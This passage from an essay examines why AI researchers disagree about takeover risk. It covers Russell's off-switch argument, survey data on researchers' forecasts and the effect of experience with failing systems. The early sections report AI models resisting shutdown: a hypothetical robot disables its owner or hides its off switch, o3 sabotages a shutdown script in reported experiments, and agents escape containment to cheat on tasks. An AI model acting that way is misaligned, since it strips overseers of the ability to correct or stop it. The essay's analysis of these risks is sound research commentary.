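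If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1 percent chance that the robot will be switched off before fetching it, leaving the person alone gives an expected reward of 0.99. Pressing the button raises that to 1. A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore press the button unless doing so lowers its reward by more than 0.01. The same reasoning explains why the factory planner disabled an alarm, but here the threat is to the machine itself, so the result looks like self-preservation.

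LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can switch it off then. He also thought an engineer would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards in its objective, or without a way to add more later.

His answers work for one cup of coffee but less well for larger jobs. Suppose the robot has to make a cup on each of 1,000 mornings. A 1 percent chance that someone switches it off for good on the first morning now means an expected loss of 10 cups, a thousand times more than when it had one cup to make. A penalty of 5 cups for disabling a person would stop the one-cup robot but not this one. An engineer could set the penalty at a million cups, which would stop both, but the robot might then hide the off switch if nobody had thought to penalise that. A robot that pursues only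 its present objective also has a reason to stop engineers from adding a safeguard that would make it fetch less coffee.

Russell therefore won the narrow argument that an ordinary goal can be enough to make a machine resist being switched off, without any inherited wish to dominate. But his example assumes a robot that maximises a single reward, understands that a person might stop it, and has a button that works. LeCun could accept the whole calculation and still doubt that anybody would build such a robot.

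### What trained models do when someone might stop them

Unlike the coffee robot's goal, a modern model's goals emerge from training. If a program marks a model's code during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to write good code or to do whatever gets high marks. As in the coin experiment, both kinds of model score the same until something changes, in this case when the marking program makes a mistake. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. It would bring a model closer to Russell's example, because anyone who corrects the marking or ends the task could prevent the model from getting its reward.

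In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran an experiment similar to the coffee robot example. It gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could edit the file that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down.

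Nobody had given o3 a survival instinct, so this is evidence against the idea that a machine would resist shutdown only if engineers had built one in. It isn't clear evidence of a hidden goal, though. o3 had been instructed both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and it may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Two researchers at Google DeepMind tested that explanation by stating clearly that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some newer models interfered with a shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

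The agents that Bengio described to the UN Security Council in September 2026, which escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, raise the same difficulty. A reward-seeking model would behave like that, but so would one that had learned to be too persistent. The distinction matters for takeover because a model that is too persistent about one task has little reason to care what happens after the task ends, which is LeCun's point about the delivered coffee. A model that seeks reward in general could also value future tasks, which would give it a reason to permanently prevent people from switching it off.

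## Did experience with failing systems cause the difference?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment to finish a task is dangerous or faulty. The common explanation is that they have spent their careers working with different machines. On this account, frequent contact with brittle machines lowers a researcher's estimate of takeover risk, mainly by making them expect capable AI to take longer to develop. The hypothesis implies that Rodney Brooks would worry more if he had spent 30 years with machines that kept getting better.

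Brooks has given much the same explanation himself. In an interview quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk vende humo según el mayor experto en inteligencia artificial*, he said that those who had raised the alarm, such as Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk, did not work in AI. He said that people who did work in it knew how hard it was to make anything succeed on a commercial scale. This was wrong as a generalisation, since Stuart Russell and Shane Legg had also raised the alarm and both worked in AI. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford in Luckbox, Brooks described a community he had belonged to in the 1980s and 1990s that tried to simulate adaptive behaviour. He said there had been little progress since, and that "some things just take hundreds of years to achieve".

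People often misjudge why they believe things, so this testimony is only preliminary evidence. The gap the hypothesis has to explain may also be small. In 2017, when deep learning was advancing quickly and robots were not, Walsh found that roboticists' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was only four years later than AI researchers'.

### How much should a failure count?

Suppose a roboticist gives HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050, then spends a year watching robots drop things. The robots would probably have dropped things either way. Say such failures are 80 percent likely if HLMI will arrive by 2050 and 95 percent likely if it won't. The updated estimate is:

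(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.4 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 46 percent

A year of failures has lowered the estimate by only four points, because failures were to be expected under both possibilities. If the roboticist also gives a 30 percent chance that capable AI would seek power and a 20 percent chance that it would succeed, the risk of takeover by 2050 falls from 3 percent to about 2.7 percent.

Other observations would justify a bigger change. The figures below are all illustrative, and each row starts from 50 percent.

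| What the researcher sees | Likelihood if HLMI arrives by 2050 | Likelihood if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures today | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| The same failures in 2045 | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| Ten ordinary failures, counted as independent | 11% | 60% | 15% |
| Systems that stop failing | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Failures are stronger evidence against a forecast of HLMI as its deadline approaches, because by then a world on course for HLMI should look different from one that is not. They are also stronger evidence against a theory that predicted success. Hans Moravec's 1999 schedule predicted robots with the abilities of a mouse by 2020, so clumsy robots in 2020 were good evidence against it, but not against a forecast that software would advance first.

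The third row shows how a career of failures can mislead a roboticist, who ends up at 15 percent by treating ten failures as separate pieces of evidence. Robots in different laboratories tend to fail for the same few reasons, such as hands that can't feel what they are holding and a shortage of training data. After one robot drops a cup, nine more dropped cups are almost certain whether HLMI is 20 or 200 years away, so they should barely change the estimate. Failures with different causes are closer to independent. Before 2012, AI researchers could point to disappointing results in vision, speech, translation and grasping, which together were better evidence for long timelines than repeated failures at the same task.

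According to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), experts tend to be reliable on repetitive tasks, on problems they can break into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique problems without feedback. A roboticist finds out within seconds whether a prediction about a grasp was correct, but nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks's good record on household robots is therefore weak support for his views on AI in general. Grace and colleagues argue, however, that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past puts them in a good position to make educated guesses.

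Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs "grind", or a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. A failure is most useful when it helps researchers tell which of these is needed. If a robot still drops the cup after engineers have given it a thousand times more data, a missing idea becomes a better explanation than a lack of effort.

### Failures that make takeover more believable

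The hypothesis assumes that failing machines look weak, but some look strong and misdirected. For example, an engineer might reward a walking robot for moving its head forward as fast as possible, and find that it has learned to topple over because a fall moves the head faster than a clumsy step. The robot ends up on the floor, like the ones at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but it fell because its learning program was very good at maximizing a reward that the engineer had chosen badly.

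Someone who sees this often may find Russell's argument about badly specified objectives more convincing. If the roboticist above raises the chance that capable AI would seek power from 30 to 40 percent, the overall risk becomes 0.46 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 3.7 percent, even with the longer timeline. It was 3 percent before either kind of failure. A decade of experience with unreliable robots could therefore make someone more worried about AI takeover.

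There is a little evidence for this effect. In Vael Gates's interviews, reinforcement learning researchers, whose systems are especially prone to such surprises, were more sympathetic to the alignment argument than computer vision researchers. Anca Dragan studied how robots could work out what people want, then went on to run AI safety at Google DeepMind. But people who already cared about the problem may have chosen that research. At most, these cases show that the hypothesis should be limited to failures of ability, since failures of purpose could have the opposite effect.

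### Familiarity with the arguments

Perhaps sceptics haven't come across the case for concern. Field tested this by emailing 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. Most of the AI safety group were recruited through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

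Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument from instrumental incentives, or had only heard of it, while 21 percent knew it at least fairly well. Respondents who knew such terms tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

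The link is weak, however. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Much of the correlation may also come from the few safety researchers, who averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for the academics. If the safety researchers also rated their familiarity about two points higher than everyone else did, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

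Field's survey included an experiment that tested the effect of arguments more directly. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were Russell's account of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a comparison. Respondents rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage clearly changed their views. The test was limited, since the passages took only a few minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments for years before they acted on them, so knowing the arguments wasn't enough for them either.

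Knowing the vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Half the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most didn't know the phrase.

One of Field's results does fit the hypothesis about experience. Respondents who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent were less likely to work in engineering, and the most worried were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning methods. Field relates this to machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, whereas people with a more philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments about things no present machine could do. If this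 distinction explains the result, years of working with real systems may teach people to distrust such thought experiments as well as to expect slow progress. But safety researchers are again a likely cause of the pattern, because they specialise in different methods.

### Watching systems improve

Deep learning researchers also learned from experience, often by proving doubters wrong. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that these successes don't predict the future, and notes that some in the field had forecast imminent self-driving cars and the end of various professions. A run of successes can mislead just as a run of failures can. If engineers beat many benchmarks by adding data and computing power, those successes share a cause and may end together when engineers can't add more.

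People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same system. In 2019 and early 2020, an interviewer asked 25 experts in machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and related fields what stood between deep learning and HLMI. They named 40 limitations, and all of them thought deep learning useful. They disagreed over five questions:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- how well they generalise
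- whether they can build causal explanations
- whether planning will emerge by itself in a complex enough environment
- whether a system has to learn by acting in the real world

Optimists expected more data and computing power to overcome the limitations, or thought the missing abilities were not essential. Pessimists, who often reasoned from what they knew about animal intelligence, saw the same limitations as signs that the field lacked a basic insight.

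The interviewer chose the experts for variety, so their numbers can't show which view was more common. The optimists were well aware of the failures. One of them argued that anyone who gave HLMI only a 0.1 percent chance within ten years must be more than 99 percent sure that many reasonable models of progress were wrong. The pessimists listed language and reasoning among the missing abilities, and language models soon gained much of both, largely through scale. This supports the optimists' case for deep learning, but it doesn't settle whether physical skill will follow.

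Most researchers who watched this progress still doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the AAAI in which 76 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. In the paper's own 2024 survey, 51 percent of AI researchers considered AGI inevitable and 24 percent did not.

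Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting powerful AI therefore allows for concern about takeover but doesn't lead most people to it. This is a problem for any explanation based only on when researchers expect powerful AI, whether those expectations come from working with failing robots or with improving language models.

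### Who chooses which field

Researchers may have held their views before they chose their field. A student who thinks intelligence depends on having a body has a reason to go into robotics, and one who thinks a large enough network can learn almost anything has a reason to go into deep learning. Their opinions would later differ as the hypothesis predicts, even if their work had not changed them. Legg, for example, settled on his 2028 date for human-level AI about a decade before he co-founded DeepMind.

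The best data on this come from public predictions, but one well-known analysis of them was flawed. Armstrong and Sotala started from 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that 34 percent of the experts and 39 percent of the non-experts had predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, and concluded that the experts did no better. Brooks relied on that conclusion in 2014.

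Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a result in that paper rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column taken to identify experts recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and one option was "expert authority". Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

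Once AI Impacts had sorted the predictors by occupation, clear differences appeared. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

The 18-year gap between the two groups is much larger than the gap between roboticists and AI researchers in Walsh's survey. Both groups worked with AI systems that often failed, so experience with failure can't easily explain the 18-year gap. Self-selection can explain it more easily, since few people would devote a career to AGI if they didn't expect it until 2150. Walsh also expected AGI researchers to be inclined to predict early dates.

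Other explanations also fit. AGI researchers might know something that others don't, or they might underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy). AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares the patterns that self-selection, better knowledge and the planning fallacy would each produce, and finds that all three roughly match the data. To separate selection from experience, someone would have to survey students before they chose a field and again ten years later.

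### Money, reputation and past disappointments

Employers give researchers reasons to hold opinions that suit the employer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in firms were more likely than those in universities or the public sector to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Field's survey, respondents from industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, but there were too few of them for the difference to mean much.

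But self-interest could lead a company either to play down the danger, which may help it avoid regulation, or to warn of extinction, which advertises how powerful its product could become. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, but Meta, a competitor, did not. Because self-interest could explain either answer, it is weak evidence about why people answered as they did. Bengio's admission of motivated reasoning is more useful because it concerns one person's change of mind, but he was a university researcher protecting his life's work, not a salary from an AI company.

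Concern for reputation could also affect the dates researchers predict. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the suspicion that people forecast AI 15 to 25 years ahead because that is soon enough to make their work seem important and late enough that a wrong forecast won't embarrass them during their careers. When Armstrong repeated the analysis with the corrected groups, 54 percent of AGI researchers and 27 percent of other AI researchers had chosen dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

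Memories of past disappointments are a more promising explanation. AI has gone through several "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who had watched those dates pass had good reason to distrust new predictions. Brooks, who listed around 30 false dawns, drew this lesson, and so did Alan Bundy.

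But Hinton also lived through the AI winters. He worked on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and they eventually succeeded, which taught him that confident sceptics could be wrong. Researchers drew different lessons from those years depending on whether their own approach had recovered, so explaining the difference by memories of the winters is a version of the experience hypothesis, applied to a whole career.

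### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), a work in the sociology of technology, gives a more general account of how closeness to a technology affects people's confidence in it. It argues that people one step removed, such as managers and committed users, are the most certain. The people who build the technology are often unsure about it, because they have seen the failed tests and awkward compromises. Uncertainty is also higher among outsiders and supporters of rival technologies. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle, forming the trough.

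This describes the argument over humanoid robots quite well. Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose companies would profit from such robots, expect them to do skilled work within a few years. Brooks, who has built robots for decades, has dismissed Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot says Elon*). He is also a rival in MacKenzie's sense, since his current company sells robots on wheels.

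The trough is harder to apply to takeover, because builders can doubt two different things. Roboticists mostly doubt that their machines will work, so takeover seems remote to them. It seems less remote to Hinton and Bengio, who doubt that people can control machines that do work. Working closely with a technology could increase both doubts, so it doesn't predict whether a researcher will be calm or alarmed. It also doesn't explain why Yann LeCun, who is as close to neural networks as Hinton, is so confident that people will stay in control. Brooks wasn't expressing uncertainty either when he said "centuries."

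O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the idea that the researchers closest to AI are less certain about it. They show that researchers hold a wide range of views, but people can disagree widely even when each of them is quite sure. They also don't compare researchers closer to the technology with those further away. Three-quarters of their respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI. Their main comparison is with the British public, 28 percent of whom thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9 percent of the researchers. This shows that insiders were more optimistic than outsiders, but MacKenzie's most distinctive claim is about how certain the people between those two groups are.

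Builders may not be the best judges of their own systems. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to spot their models' shortcomings. It was also hard to tell builders from users, as it is in AI. An engineer who connects a language model to a robot arm is building a robotic system but using the model, and may be realistic about the arm while trusting the model too much.

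### Language models as a natural test

In the early 2020s, language models began to succeed at many tasks that earlier systems had failed at, while household robots remained clumsy. This was close to a natural experiment. If working with brittle systems had caused researchers' doubts, those whose own systems stopped failing should have changed their minds most, and roboticists least. The change should also have been large. With the illustrative figures used earlier, someone whose estimate had fallen to 46 percent because of failures would raise it to 77 percent after seeing the failures stop.

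The Expert Surveys show the kind of change the hypothesis predicts. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, machine learning researchers began to predict much earlier dates for HLMI, but their median estimate of the danger once HLMI exists did not rise. The surveys did not follow a comparison group of roboticists, so they can't show whether people whose own machines still failed changed their predictions less.

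The best-known individuals provide a rough comparison:

| Researcher | Did their own kind of system stop failing? | Did they become much more worried? | Does the hypothesis fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | No |
| Rodney Brooks | No | No | Yes |
| Melanie Mitchell | No | No | Yes |
| Douglas Hofstadter | No | Yes | No |

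The strongest evidence comes from Bengio, who said that the incompetence of the systems in his laboratory had made it difficult to feel threatened. Hofstadter fits the explanation least well, because his own analogy-making programs had not suddenly improved when other people's machines changed his mind. Four matches out of six is also weak evidence, since six coin tosses produce four or more heads about a third of the time.

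A looser version of the hypothesis fits all six. Perhaps each person was waiting for machines to pass a particular test, whoever built them. Hofstadter cared about language and thought, and GPT-4 passed his test. LeCun wants a machine that understands the physical world as well as a cat does, and Brooks wants one that can cope with an ordinary house. But we can always pick a test afterwards that fits whether somebody changed their mind. Brooks wrote some of his tests down in advance, but his timeline hardly moved when language models passed the one about understanding code.

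Researchers with similar experience also reached opposite conclusions. Hofstadter and Mitchell had worked with much the same machines, as had Hinton and LeCun, and Moravec and Brooks. Yet Hofstadter, Hinton and Moravec expected AI to overtake humanity, or feared that it might, while Mitchell, LeCun and Brooks were unpersuaded.

These examples can't settle the question, because the people are famous partly for their opinions, and a researcher whose estimate rose from 5 percent to 8 percent wouldn't make the news. People who make public predictions may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public statements, the median prediction was that human-level AI would be more likely than not by 2037. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a median of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the definitions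 differed.

Walsh's survey could be the baseline for a better test. He recorded the dates that roboticists and AI researchers gave in early 2017, before language models became impressive. Someone could now put his questions to authors from the same conferences, and also ask how reliable their own systems had become. If brittle systems caused the doubt, AI researchers' dates should have become earlier by much more than roboticists' dates, and the roboticists whose robots had improved most should have changed their dates most. If everyone's dates had moved by about the same amount, failures in a researcher's own laboratory would be a poor explanation for their doubts.
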